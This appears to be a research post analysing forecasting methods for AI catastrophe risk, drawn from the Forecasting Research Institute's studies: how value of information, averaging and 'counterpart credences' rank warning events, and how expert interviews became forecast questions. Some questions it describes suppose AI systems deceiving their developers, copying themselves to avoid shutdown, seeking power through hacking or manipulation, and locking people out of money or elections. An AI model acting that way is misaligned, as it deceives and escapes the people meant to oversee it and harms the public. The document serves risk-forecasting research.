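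Other summaries of the same answers give quite different results. Dividing the average of the eight risk estimates after the event by the average before it gives a relative risk of roughly 6, assuming the other seven estimates barely changed. The median is close to 1, so anyone who saw only the median would miss the flag.

In the adversarial collaboration, FRI ranked questions by the median of individual scores, which placed some flags low in the ranking. One such event was AI killing people in two separate incidents by 2030, the second deadlier than the first. The skeptics' median forecast for this event was 0.25%, and their median estimate of AI risk was 0.1%, or 1.3% if the event happened. A single person with those three forecasts would have a POM VOI of about 0.7%, but the median of the skeptics' individual scores was 0.01%, because the three medians did not come from one typical skeptic.

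FRI's choice also affected which questions advanced to longer forecasts in the trees study. The superforecasters first spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and FRI ranked the questions by median VOI. The disempowerment question advanced because it had the highest VOD. A question about AI causing mass deaths by 2050 did not advance, since its score depended on a single person, whose answer has little effect on a median. FRI later included it in a supplementary survey, and it had the highest mean POM VOI of any question the superforecasters rated, at 6.34%. The 62 questions that never received longer forecasts may include other flags that only one superforecaster noticed.

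McCaslin and colleagues used the mean for their main results because, in so small a sample, an apparent outlier may represent a real group in the wider population. They also considered whether the 25% was a slip, such as a misplaced decimal point, but concluded that it was probably genuine because the person had combined a low probability with a large update. Their argument for the mean is reasonable, since if one superforecaster in eight really would multiply their estimate by 100, it would be odd to discard that answer because the other seven disagreed.

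However, one person cannot show how big a faction is. A view held by one superforecaster in a hundred would still turn up in about 8% of samples of eight, and the mean would then give it more than twelve times its proper weight. This person also may not have held the view for long. In the one-minute round two months earlier, the same forecaster's answers about the disempowerment event, which was worded identically, gave a POM VOI of 1.8%. Their highest-scoring question in that round, at 43%, was whether experts would judge extinction-level pathogens to be feasible and cheap. It scored 1.2% in the later survey, though FRI had finished writing its criteria between the two rounds. Across all the superforecasters and all the questions due by 2030, VOI scores in the two rounds were almost uncorrelated (0.03).

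FRI ran two checks on the means. The first converted each person's scores to z-scores, which measure how far a question is above or below that person's own average, so that people who give extreme answers everywhere don't dominate. This put the pathogens question first among those due by 2030, ahead of disempowerment. The second repeatedly resampled the forecasters and compared questions in pairs. The disempowerment question ranked higher in 83% of its comparisons, but if the simulation drew eight people with replacement, as is usual, the outlier would have been in about two-thirds of the samples. None of the differences in mean POM VOI between questions due by 2030 was statistically significant.

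A mean is more useful than a median for finding flags, because a high mean shows that at least one person's beliefs would change a lot. It doesn't show whose, or whether anyone else's would. The obvious remedy is to publish each person's P(c), P(U) and P(U|c) side by side, and to ask anyone with an extreme answer to give it again a few weeks later.

### Counterpart credences

Better averaging would not solve a more basic problem with using VOI to find flags. VOI weights an update by the forecaster's own probability for the event, and that probability may be exactly what the forecaster has got wrong. Counterpart credences borrow the probability from the other side instead. FRI's proposal did not include a formula, but the simplest one that fits the description is

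counterpart credence = Q(c) × P(U|c) + Q(not c) × P(U|not c),

where Q is the other side's probability and the conditional forecasts remain the person's own. The result is the average estimate that the person would hold after learning whether c happened, if the other side were right about how likely it was.

McCaslin and colleagues report that the five concerned experts who rated the disempowerment event in the trees study gave it a 37% chance on average. Combining that with the outlying superforecaster's conditional forecasts gives an average later estimate of about 3.7% (37% of 10% plus 63% of 0.05%), which is 37 times the superforecaster's current estimate. One of the five experts gave the event only a 5% chance, but even that would lead to an average later estimate of 0.55%, more than five times the current one. The superforecaster's low estimate of the risk by 2100 therefore depends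 heavily on being right about the disempowerment event, which will be settled by 2030.

The same calculation gives a very different result for Blake and Yael, whose estimates would barely change. Using Yael's 31.5% probability for METR's finding changes Blake's average later estimate from 0.20% to 0.204%, and using Blake's 15% changes Yael's from 22.9% to 21.1%. Their disagreement about the risk therefore has little to do with how likely they think the finding is.

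An expected estimate such as 3.7% is easier to interpret than the result of putting the borrowed probability into the VOI formula. With the experts' 37%, the formula gives about 17 times the superforecaster's maximum VOI. A share of 1,700% makes no sense as a percentage of uncertainty removed, but it does reflect how much more the superforecaster would learn, by the experts' estimate, than the superforecaster thinks possible.

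A skeptic could object that the calculation changes only one part of their view. The superforecaster's 10% makes sense only if the event is very rare in futures without a catastrophe, happening in about 0.45% of them. If the event had a 37% chance, it would presumably happen in many futures that turn out fine, and seeing it would be much weaker evidence. The superforecaster might then argue that they should respond to the experts by lowering the 10% and keeping P(U) at 0.1%.

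That is a good objection to treating 3.7% as the estimate the superforecaster ought to have today. It has less force if the figure is only meant to show how far they would move. The superforecaster has said they would be at 10% if the event happened, and seeing it happen would not show them how likely it had been. If they already expect to dismiss the event as more ordinary than they had thought, then 10% was never their real conditional forecast, and the event was a weaker flag than it looked.

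### Three rankings of the same events

The table ranks five red flags for a skeptic who starts at 0.1%. The first row describes the outlying superforecaster, and the second describes an invented variant. The last three rows describe an imaginary skeptic who holds the skeptics' median forecasts from Rosenberg and colleagues, and they use the concerned camp's medians as the other side's probabilities. The POM VOI figures in those rows are therefore not the camp's own median scores.

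| Event by 2030 | Skeptic's P(c) | Other side's P(c) | Relative risk | POM VOI | Counterpart credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment | 0.5% | 37% | 100 | 25% | 3.7% |
| The same, if nearly unthinkable | 0.01% | 37% | 100 | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| Two increasingly deadly AI incidents | 0.25% | 5% | 13 | 0.7% | 0.16% |
| METR finds self-copying ability | 1% | 25% | 10 | 1.8% | 0.32% |
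| Median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 5% | 30% | 10 | 10.5% | 0.34% |

Relative risk ranks the two disempowerment cases joint first and the deadly incidents above METR's finding. Ranking by VOI moves the question about superforecasters from joint last to second, mainly because the skeptic gives it the highest probability, and moves the nearly unthinkable case to last. Counterpart credence returns that case to the top because it uses the experts' 37% instead of the skeptic's probability. The deadly incidents come last on this measure because even the concerned camp gives them only a 5% chance.

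Relative risk is the simplest way to search for flags, and it needs only one person's forecasts. But it ranks an event with a one-in-a-billion chance that would make catastrophe certain above everything in the table, and people can easily invent many such events. VOI removes them, but it also removes flags like the one in the second row, which a skeptic might most regret having ignored. Counterpart credence seems the best of the three for this debate, because it keeps an improbable event on the list only if someone on the other side thinks it could well happen.

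One drawback of this ranking is that it depends on the choice of counterpart. A group that gave high probabilities to every alarming event would push them all to the top. Another is that both sides have to forecast the same question with the same wording. In the trees study, each expert saw only a random selection of questions, so four to six experts answered each question, and one expert with unusual forecasts could change the order.

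Counterpart credence also misses flags whose likelihood the two camps agree on. Both camps gave a solution to alignment a 5% chance, so substituting the skeptics' probability leaves the median concerned participant's counterpart credence at 25%. The measure therefore fails to pick out one of the largest green flags in either study. Finding such flags requires looking at the size of the update by itself.

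## How candidate events are drawn from experts and turned into questions

Someone has to think of an event and put it into words before it can be ranked. FRI's trees study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, documents this step in detail, from the interviews to the final wording. FRI wanted questions with high value of information, and several of its choices made flags harder to find.

### The plan behind the trees

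Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) described conditional trees in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* shortly before the study began. A conditional tree leads from near-term events to a distant outcome, with a probability on each branch. In their illustration, AI does either well or badly on a software engineering test by 2030, and world economic growth then either exceeds 15% a year by 2045 or doesn't. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 ranges from 1% to 20% across the four resulting paths.

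They proposed scoring each event by an "Evidence Ratio". Leaving out a constant in the denominator, it is

|mean P(U|c) − mean P(U|not c)| / average standard deviation of the forecasts within each branch.

A good event separates the two branches and brings forecasters closer together within each one. P(c) does not appear in the formula, so a nearly impossible event can score well. In a footnote, Karger and colleagues advise question writers to aim for an "optimally-informative zone" between events that are too unlikely and events that would barely affect the risk. For example, a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of nuclear extinction, but they put its chance below 0.001%. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely, at perhaps 1% to 10%, but would barely change that risk.

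The ratio is also low for an event that only one person finds decisive, because a single outlying answer increases the spread as well as the gap. If eight forecasters started from the same estimate and only one changed it in response to the event, the ratio would stay below 0.8 however large the change.

### An hour with each expert

The proposal was for teams of forecasters to build the trees, but FRI instead interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters individually. It wanted people with high and low estimates of the risk, and people who did and didn't expect advanced AI within thirty years. But it found the experts through its funders and its own contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%, while only one put it below 1%. FRI chose the three superforecasters partly to make up for this. Red flags matter most for skeptics, but most interviewees were already worried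 about AI and were describing what would worry people like themselves.

The interviewer spent up to ten minutes explaining conditional trees and mentioned a $1,000 prize for producing one of the most valuable questions. The interviewee then gave P(U) as a single number. In their published guide, McCaslin and colleagues tell interviewers not to accept conditional forecasts such as "very probable, if we do nothing". One interviewee would still say only that the risk was between 0.1% and 50%.

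After a few minutes on the main forces driving the risk, the interviewee brainstormed events that could happen by the first date, usually 2030. Each event had to be at least 10% likely and raise P(U) a lot. The interviewer read the list back and asked for the best event, or for a combination joined by "and" or "or". The interviewee filled in details and gave P(U|c), and the interviewer added the event to a diagram of the tree. They then did the same for two later dates. FRI had planned to use 2030, 2050 and 2070, but it let interviewees choose their own dates because the planned ones worked badly for people who expected advanced AI soon.

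Several experts said the format made them think in new ways. But interviewers often ran out of time, and a few interviewees (mostly older professors, according to FRI) wouldn't keep to the format, which made their ideas hard or impossible to turn into questions.

The interviewers did not ask for P(c), which McCaslin and colleagues regret. Without it, they couldn't confirm that an event met the 10% minimum, calculate its value to the person who proposed it, or tell flags from cruxes. The sample script they published afterward includes the question.

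### What the 10% minimum kept out

The minimum capped any rise in P(U) at tenfold, but the cap mattered only to interviewees with low estimates, since an estimate of 25% can at most quadruple. The actual updates were much smaller. The average event in the interviews multiplied P(U) by 1.89, and the middle half of the multiples were between 1.3 and 2.

The minimum also applied to the interviewee's own probability, so an event that a concerned expert considered plausible could pass even if a skeptic thought it almost impossible. The disempowerment question came through the interviews this way, and one superforecaster later gave the event a 0.5% chance. The rule was fairly good at admitting red flags for skeptics that concerned experts took seriously, but worse at admitting events that both camps considered unlikely, such as a solution to the alignment problem.

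Rare events could also enter later in a tree, because the 10% minimum could be conditional on an earlier event. Three events in a row, each with a 10% chance given the ones before, have a 0.1% chance of all happening, so the whole path could be a flag even though every step met the minimum. FRI mostly lost these paths when it rated the events separately. It recovered a few in a later survey by asking superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of answers to four of the top questions.

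Interviewees still tended to propose dramatic, improbable events over duller, more likely ones. McCaslin and colleagues list this as a problem and suspect that their technique encouraged it. They also consider raising the minimum probability, partly because experts often give dangers in their own field higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The tendency to propose dramatic, improbable events would be useful to someone looking for flags, however.

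The most serious gap was in green flags. Interviewers asked for bad news by default, and for good news only if P(U) started very high or became high after the first events. McCaslin and colleagues say they had no very principled reason for this. Some interviewees proposed reassuring events, such as a clever way around the alignment problem or a new generation of researchers who took the problem seriously, but none of the interview questions that received longer forecasts describes plainly good news.

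### From a rough idea to a question

Most interviewees had little practice writing forecasting questions, so FRI had a team of eight write them. One writer drafted several versions of each idea, the others commented, and the person who had conducted the interview made the final decision. The writers considered how well each version preserved the original idea, whether anyone could determine the answer, and how much effort forecasters would need to answer it. They also looked for false positives, in which the criteria are met without the event the expert had in mind, and false negatives, in which the event happens but doesn't meet the criteria.

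McCaslin and colleagues also aimed to adjust thresholds or remove conditions that made an answer too predictable. This was sensible for raising the value of information, but it weakens flags. Writing criteria for so many ideas also took time. They count 75 questions, but their appendix has no criteria for fifteen of the ideas, three of them because they resembled others. The unfinished ones include an entirely new weapon as revolutionary as the atomic bomb and an AI that founds and runs a major company alone.

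The disempowerment question began as an expert's description of a "warning shot", an early disaster that reveals a larger danger. AI would lock many people out of control over their lives in some administrative domain, for example by putting them on a blacklist. This would cause significant harm, and the response would be inadequate. In the final version, any one of five things by 2030 is enough:

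- AI systems keep at least 1% of a country's population from some or all of their money for a year, or freeze domestic assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for as long.
- They prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election.
- They restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for three months.
- They restrict internet access for more than 10% of a population for three months.
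- They legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year.

The writers gave forecasters real figures for comparison. For example, about 2.5% of voting-age Americans cannot vote because of felony convictions, which is half the threshold for elections.

The criteria no longer mention serious harm or an inadequate response, which makes false positives more likely. British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 over suspected financial crime, equivalent to more than 1% of the country's population if each account belonged to a different person. If banks handed such decisions to AI and the freezes lasted a year, the answer could be yes even though no one had lost control. A government that used AI for censorship might also meet the internet condition. There could be false negatives too, because an AI could shut 4% of voters out of an election, or take over the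 courts, without meeting any of the five conditions.

This breadth may help explain why superforecasters gave such different answers. Forecasters who pictured AI seizing power would think the event very unlikely and be horrified by it, while those who pictured automated bureaucracy would think it fairly likely and hardly react. McCaslin and colleagues' data can't show which the forecasters had in mind.

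Other questions changed in different ways between the interview and the final wording.

| What the interviewee described | What the criteria require |
|---|---|
| AI with control over physical systems has lethal consequences, and the policy response is inadequate | By 2050, AI causes over a million deaths within a year that no human in charge intended, and experts judge that the world's response has cut the chance of a repeat by less than 10% |
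| Deceptive AI systems cause costly harm, nobody has good ideas about what to do, and politicians show little interest | AI causes at least 200 deaths or $2 billion of damage by 2040, and does so again at least two years later, by 2050 |
| A deployed system does something bad or deceptive, and an investigation finds that it wasn't a mistake | Any one of three events by 2030, including a top laboratory reporting that its own advanced system behaved deceptively |
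| Safety leaders at four AI organizations see a 95% chance that human-level AI built with current methods would cause extinction | Their median answer in 2030 is above 50%, for extinction within twenty years |
| An AI disaster leads the US, China and others to coordinate closely under people experienced in existential risk | By 2050, the US and China belong to a body that verifies AI standards, has a budget of at least $20 million and has leaders who understand existential risk |

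The question about costly harm replaces something vague with something countable. If a second disaster follows the first after two years, people probably hadn't dealt with the cause. But the criteria do not mention deception, so two unrelated accidents involving automated vehicles or aircraft could satisfy them. The question about a deployed system is looser still, because a laboratory could meet it by publishing the results of a staged test in which nobody was harmed. In the last two rows, the writers lowered a threshold and removed a disaster, so the final events are less extreme than the ones the interviewees described.

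### How "and" and "or" change a flag

McCaslin and colleagues recommend joining conditions with "and" to combine several weak signs into a stronger one, and with "or" when one strong sign would miss too many of the relevant cases. Ten of their 25 alignment questions combine different themes, eight with "and" and two with "or".

A broad "or" can destroy a flag. Suppose a skeptic whose risk estimate is 0.1% gives a 0.1% chance to an AI taking control of a national election, and would go to 20% if it happened. The event would multiply her estimate by 200. A writer who wants a likelier question adds "or a government uses AI to restrict travel". She gives that a 9.9% chance and would stay at 0.1% if it happened. Assuming the two events never occur together, her estimate after learning that one of them had happened would be

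(0.1% × 20% + 9.9% × 0.1%) / 10% ≈ 0.3%.

The new question meets the 10% minimum, but a yes answer would raise her estimate threefold instead of 200-fold. She would still raise it to 20% if she learned that the AI had taken control of the election, but the question no longer covers that.

Leaving out an "and" can have a different effect, because the broader question may combine good and bad news. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk from AI at 20% and imagines a deadly AI accident. She would go to 40% if governments responded badly and 10% if they responded well. If she thinks a good response is twice as likely as a bad one, her average estimate after the accident is still 20%, so a question about the accident alone looks worthless. Separate questions about an accident with a bad response and an accident with a good response would give her a red flag and a green flag.

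After the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published a summary of the study, a reader asked why the experts would become more worried after a disempowerment event, when such a shock might push governments to act. FRI replied that only a handful of experts had answered, and suggested that they might expect this kind of event to provoke too weak a reaction or to be especially hard to recover from. In the adversarial collaboration, by contrast, the concerned group said it would be less worried after a series of increasingly deadly incidents, mostly because it expected people to respond. Many people belonged to both groups, but the two studies asked about different events and few experts answered the disempowerment question, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from the wording.

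### The one-minute screen

The quick screen that followed ranked questions by median score, so an event could score zero even if three of the eight superforecasters found it decisive.

FRI did not have enough of the experts' time to have them rate every question, so five colleagues and collaborators who knew the concerned experts well ranked the questions for them. These rankings matched the experts' later ratings poorly. Of the thirteen questions that advanced, two were popular questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and two were picked at random, as a check, from those that both groups had ranked in the bottom half. One of the random picks, about AI making purchases on its own, later came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

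Even so, the whole procedure seems to have produced better questions than the usual alternatives. For events due by 2030, superforecasters' scores for the interview questions averaged nine times their scores for popular questions from Metaculus and another site, Manifold (p = 0.025). Without one superforecaster's extreme answer on disempowerment, the ratio would be about six, based on the published averages. The popular questions were also an easy comparison, since nobody had designed them to be informative about extinction.

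### Older ways of choosing warning signs

Military and intelligence analysts faced a similar problem during the Cold War. They kept lists of steps that an adversary would probably take before attacking, such as calling up reservists or moving field hospitals forward. A good indicator was a step they would expect to see before a war but not during an exercise. This is the idea behind a likelihood ratio, though analysts seldom put numbers on it. They also looked for several signs at once because most had innocent explanations, whereas a flag has to be strong evidence by itself.

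Analysts also use high-impact/low-probability analysis, which is closer to a search for flags. They assume that an unlikely event has occurred, work out the ways it could have happened, and list what an observer would see in each case. This produces candidate events without requiring anyone to think them likely.

In assumption-based planning, which the RAND Corporation developed for the US Army, planners start from a plan instead of a threat. They list the assumptions the plan depends on and pick out those that could fail. For each one, they define a "signpost", an event or threshold showing that the assumption has become less safe. The same approach could help to find red flags for a skeptic. If her low estimate of AI risk depends on the belief that people will always be able to switch off a dangerous system, an interviewer can ask her what would show that belief to be wrong. That question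 is easier to answer than a general request for alarming events.

The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and each member writes down why. A forecaster could similarly imagine that it is 2031 and her P(U) is much higher or lower, then explain what happened. This would bring out events that she might otherwise dismiss as too unlikely to mention. However, describing an event vividly may make it seem more probable, so she should give its probability separately, preferably on another day.

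### Writing questions with language models

Interviews are slow and expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could help generate or filter questions. Researchers have since tried both, though the main methods they describe are not designed to find red or green flags.

*CruxBench* (2026) tests how well models can write cruxes for long-range questions. Each model writes several yes-or-no questions that should be answered before the ultimate question is. The researchers then use data from a forecasting platform to compare forecasts on the ultimate question before and after each answer. This measures how beliefs changed, rather than how forecasters said they would change, but only for the answer each question received. If an event has a 0.5% chance, then 199 times out of 200 the researchers will see only how forecasts change when it doesn't happen. A model that is excellent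 at finding flags could therefore do badly on a small set of questions because none of the flags appeared.

Automatic filters can remove flags even earlier. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes the instructions for a model that judges whether a question is worth asking. Under these instructions, a good question should have "high entropy", meaning that its answer is not almost certainly true or false. Most flags would fail this test. But a good question should also be one on which two good forecasters could reasonably differ by a large amount, and a flag that one camp puts at 0.5% and the other at 37% would easily meet that criterion. A filter for flags could keep the disagreement rule and drop the entropy rule.

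Hillebrandt (2026) describes a thirteen-stage system that turns research papers into forecasting questions, with models reviewing one another's work. Its priority filter uses importance, tractability, neglectedness and urgency, but a question could do well on all four without its answer changing anyone's estimate of a distant risk. Another proposal, *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, would extend FRI's work on value of information to draw out the models behind experts' forecasts. The post argues that experts' disagreements about new technologies concern basic causes as well as probabilities. Drawing out their models could help identify flags, because an event that contradicts someone's whole account of how AI will develop should change their beliefs substantially.

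### A search designed for flags

FRI has not published a procedure for finding flags, so the following is an inference from how the trees study worked.

The interviewer would talk to equal numbers of skeptics and concerned experts and ask both for events that would overturn their current view. Skeptics would name red flags and concerned experts green ones. There would be no 10% minimum, but each person would give P(c), P(U) and P(U|c) for every event. The interviewer would then calculate P(U|not c) on the spot and show it to them so they could see how much of their current risk estimate comes from that event.

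Without a minimum probability, people would suggest some absurd events. The interviewer could ask someone from the other camp how likely each event was and drop those that nobody took seriously. Events that both camps thought improbable would need a separate list, or the interviewer would miss green flags such as a solution to alignment.

Small probabilities would be harder to handle, because few people have practiced telling a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance. Karger and colleagues propose training forecasters in simulated worlds where they can practice judgments below 1%. After its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also planned research on better ways to elicit low-probability forecasts. Until such methods exist, an interviewer could ask experts to compare an event's likelihood with that of familiar rare events.

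The question writers would keep whatever made the event shocking, even if that left it very unlikely. They could test a draft by asking the expert who proposed the event how she would react to the least alarming outcome that meets the criteria. If an AI coup and a wave of automated account freezes would both count, but she would raise her estimate of AI risk from 0.1% to 10% only after the coup, the question is too broad. They would also write separate questions for outcomes that would raise her estimate and outcomes that would lower it.

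Finally, the screen would keep any event that would greatly change at least one person's estimate, and someone would check that answer before spending more time on the question. Having many more participants would help. The labels in McCaslin and colleagues' appendix indicate that a single interviewee supplied both questions that superforecasters later scored highest, on disempowerment and on mass deaths. In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues opened ten questions to the public on Metaculus. With a larger crowd, researchers can tell whether an unusual answer is one person's view or a common one, provided the site collects conditional forecasts and keeps each person's answers together.

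## Which events skeptics and concerned experts have named

FRI collected conditional forecasts on 37 events in the adversarial collaboration and on 23 in the trees study. Few of these events are flags for either camp as a group, because the forecasters either thought they were fairly likely or would hardly have changed their estimates of AI risk if they happened.

In the trees study, seven or eight skeptical superforecasters answered each question, as did usually four to six of the eleven concerned experts. The superforecasters' estimates of the risk averaged 0.25%, and the experts' averaged 16.8%. The study is not an independent check on the collaboration, because all eight superforecasters had just spent two months in the collaboration and FRI drew the experts from the list of candidates for that project. Where the two studies agree, the reason may partly be that the same people answered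 twice.

The table shows the camps' average answers for ten events in the trees study. RR is relative risk, and n is the number of people who answered.

| Event | Superforecasters' P(c) | RR | n | Experts' P(c) | RR | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over a million unintended deaths, ineffective response (2050) | 6% | 23 | 7 | not asked | | |
| Administrative disempowerment (2030) | 16% | 13 | 8 | 37% | 1.9 | 5 |
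| Deceptive AI (2030) | 32% | 3.2 | 8 | 66% | 1.1 | 5 |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years (2030) | 33% | 2.5 | 7 | 17% | 1.2 | 5 |
| Power-seeking system shut down (2050) | 38% | 2.4 | 8 | 54% | 1.4 | 5 |
| Extinction-level pathogens judged feasible (2030) | 39% | 1.9 | 8 | 25% | 0.8 | 5 |
| High AI investment, low safety (2070) | 38% | 1.3 | 8 | 19% | 4.2 | 5 |
| AI makes purchases on its own (2030) | 35% | 1.0 | 8 | 54% | 1.6 | 4 |
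| AI matches human experts in a test (2040) | 53% | 1.0 | 8 | 60% | 1.4 | 4 |
| No aligned AGI (2070) | 34% | 0.8 | 8 | 46% | 1.5 | 6 |

The averages in a row may not describe any one forecaster. A superforecaster who gave administrative disempowerment a 16% chance could multiply their risk estimate by at most about six, so the 13-fold average depends mainly on one outlier who thought the event much less likely. Superforecasters' answers were typically much lower, with the middle half of their relative risks on the interview questions running from 1 (no change) to 1.5.

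The ranking of the questions is also weak evidence about what either camp finds most informative. McCaslin and colleagues compared mean POM VOI between questions due in the same period and found no statistically significant difference in either camp. The lowest p-value for any pair was 0.638 after correction for multiple comparisons.

### What would alarm the superforecasters

The mass-deaths question has the largest average effect of any event in the trees study, at 23-fold, and an average probability of 6%. It is the only event in the table that is clearly a red flag by a group's averages.

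Even so, most of the effect seems to come from one person. If six of the seven superforecasters would not have changed their estimates, the seventh must have multiplied theirs by about 156, and so given the event a chance below 0.7%. But the question's mean POM VOI changed little, from 6.82% in the one-minute round to 6.34% later, while the disempowerment question's rose from 0.26% to 3.55%.

Deceptive AI is a much milder event. The question could resolve yes if a laboratory reported it, if a fault analysis found that a leading laboratory's system may have acted deceptively, or if an unintended action cost $10,000 and experts concluded that the system had been hiding its plans. For comparison, the question writers noted that a non-fatal workplace injury costs a British employer about $14,000. The superforecasters gave deceptive AI a 32% chance and would on average roughly triple their estimates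 of AI risk if it happened. That is a substantial update, but the event is too likely to count as a flag.

The superforecasters thought the shutdown of a power-seeking system slightly more likely, at 38%, and it would multiply their risk estimates by 2.4. The event would count only if developers tried to disable an AI that cost at least $5 million after it had done something such as hacking, taking over a bank account, manipulating people or copying itself. This was the most robust of the superforecasters' questions due between 2040 and 2070. In FRI's resampling check, it ranked above the others in 87% of comparisons, compared with 67% for mass deaths. Several people would have changed their estimates moderately, so the result depends less on any one of them.

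The revenue question shows that some of these answers are not very reliable. On average, the superforecasters would multiply their estimates by 2.5 if revenue from deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, doubled every two years until 2030, which put the question second among those due by 2030. But every superforecaster who answered it in the one-minute round had given it a value of zero.

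### What would alarm the concerned experts

For the concerned experts, the event with the largest average effect combined high investment with low safety. The question covers the three years after the world's total spending on computing for machine learning reaches $1 trillion. In that period, most of a panel must strongly agree that alignment looks difficult and that most economically useful systems would be dangerous, and the US Congress must mention AI safety far less often than it mentioned the pandemic in 2021. The experts gave this a 19% chance and a relative risk of 4.2.

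This is the closest to a red flag in the experts' half of the table, but the average is misleading. An estimate can rise by a factor of 4.2 only if it starts below 24%, so at least one of the less worried experts must account for much of the figure. The question's mean z-score was slightly below zero, so most of the five probably did not find it especially informative.

The experts gave administrative disempowerment a 37% chance and a relative risk of 1.9, a smaller effect than it had on the superforecasters. It was a red flag for one of the five experts, who gave it a 5% chance but would have tripled their risk estimate if it happened. It was also a flag for one superforecaster, but not for either group as a whole.

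The experts expected to learn more after 2030 than before. Their questions for 2040 to 2070 had an average POM VOI of 5.9%, compared with 0.63% for those due by 2030 (p = 0.043). McCaslin and colleagues think this difference is real because it holds when any single question or respondent is removed. There are therefore fewer early signs that would change these experts' minds than the full list suggests.

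### Why "no aligned AGI" reassured the skeptics

One question was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. To count, a system had to do well on alignment tests and on two capability tests, one covering 57 academic and professional subjects and the other programming. Leading safety researchers also had to say in a survey that they were confident the system was aligned and not just pretending to be.

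The absence of such a system would have raised the experts' estimates 1.5-fold but lowered the superforecasters' by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this absence as a sign that nobody had built AGI of any kind. The question could resolve yes in two very different ways, and each group seems to have had a different one mainly in mind.

An invented skeptic shows how this works. Her estimate of the risk is 0.25%, and she gives a 34% chance that there will be no aligned AGI in 2070. That consists of a 28% chance that there is no AGI at all, in which case she would put the risk at 0.05%, and a 6% chance that there is AGI but none of it is aligned, in which case she would put it at 0.9%. Her estimate after a yes is

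(28% × 0.05% + 6% × 0.9%) / 34% = 0.2%.

She would more than triple her estimate if she learned that AGI existed and was not aligned. A yes to the published question would still lower her estimate, because it would more likely mean that AGI had not arrived. Splitting the question in two would have given her a red flag, misaligned AGI, and a mildly reassuring event, the absence of AGI.

The absence of an aligned AGI in 2070 could itself result from the catastrophe, for example if an unaligned AI wiped out humanity in 2050. This complicates the experts' answers and may help explain why the question had a mean POM VOI of 14.7% among them, the highest in the study. Multiplying their average probability by their average relative risk suggests that they saw about 70% of the risk in futures without an aligned AGI. That describes what they fear, but it isn't much use as a warning, because in some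 of those futures the catastrophe would happen before 2070.

### Four events at once

Months after the main survey, seven of the superforecasters rated every combination of answers to four questions about disempowerment, pathogens, mass deaths and the shutdown of a power-seeking system. If all four events happened, the group's estimate would rise 10.7-fold, from 0.94% to about 10%. If none did, it would fall to a little under 0.3%.

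The starting value of 0.94% is much higher than the 0.25% in the main survey because two people raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues say the increases may reflect either the news or the exercise of thinking through scenarios. In a plain average of seven people, the 4.2% alone contributes 0.6 percentage points, so the tree reflects the views of one relatively worried superforecaster more than those of the other six.

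The four alarming events together would multiply the estimate by 10.7, while one of them, mass deaths, had a relative risk of 23 by itself. These figures are different kinds of average. The 23 is an average of forecasters' ratios, which gives great weight to people with tiny estimates. The 10.7 comes from the scenario tree, which compares average estimates and so gives more weight to people who were already worried. For example, if one forecaster would go from 0.01% to 1%, a hundredfold rise, and another from 1% to 2%, the average of their ratios is 51, but their average estimate rises only about threefold, from 0.505% to 1.5%.

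Some combinations are better red flags than most of the single events. The superforecasters gave a 2.8% chance that experts would judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and that AI would also cause mass deaths. This pair would raise their estimate 6.6-fold, to 6.2%. The chance of all four events must be lower still. It would be about 0.14% if they were independent and had the probabilities from the main survey, but they are probably linked, which would make it higher.

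The best outcome, in which none of the four events happens, has about a 30% chance if we again assume the events are independent, and links between them would probably raise that too. A few decades without any of these events would greatly reassure the skeptics, but they half expect that, so it does not count as a green flag.

### Rarer events in the adversarial collaboration

The adversarial collaboration had no 10% minimum, and its questions include more events that at least one camp thought unlikely. The next table gives each camp's median probability for an event and its median estimate of the risk if the event happened. Each camp had eleven members. The skeptics' median risk estimate started at 0.1%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the project, so an estimate from that group within this range is best read as no change.

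| Event by 2030 (growth by 2070) | Skeptics' P(c) | Skeptics' P(U) if it happens | Concerned P(c) | Concerned P(U) if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI heavily influences the result of a democratic election | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| Two increasingly deadly AI incidents | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Economic growth above 15% in a year | 2% | 0.5% | 43% | 26% |
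| War between major powers | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Investment in AI falls | 5% | 0.05% | 12% | 10% |
| Six-month pause in AI development | 3% | 0.09% | 5% | 9% |
| Alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Accepted solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

The first three rows show the skeptics' clearest red flags. The skeptics gave each event a chance of 1% or less, and each would multiply their median estimate by at least ten. None of the three would have made the concerned participants more worried. The concerned participants gave AI deciding an election only a 2% chance, so the skeptics would probably never see that flag even if the concerned participants were right.

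The concerned experts had no comparably strong red flag. The closest is war between major powers, which has an 11.5% chance of happening and would raise their estimate of AI risk from 25% to 40%, doubling the odds.

Some of these answers changed during the two-month project. FRI first asked about deadly incidents in a ten-minute forecast, then wrote more rigorous criteria and asked for about an hour's work. The incidents would have raised the concerned group's median to 37% in the quick version but lowered it to 17% in the longer one. The skeptics would have tripled their estimate in the quick version and increased it 13-fold in the longer one. Because FRI changed both the wording and the time allowed, it's impossible to tell which made the difference.

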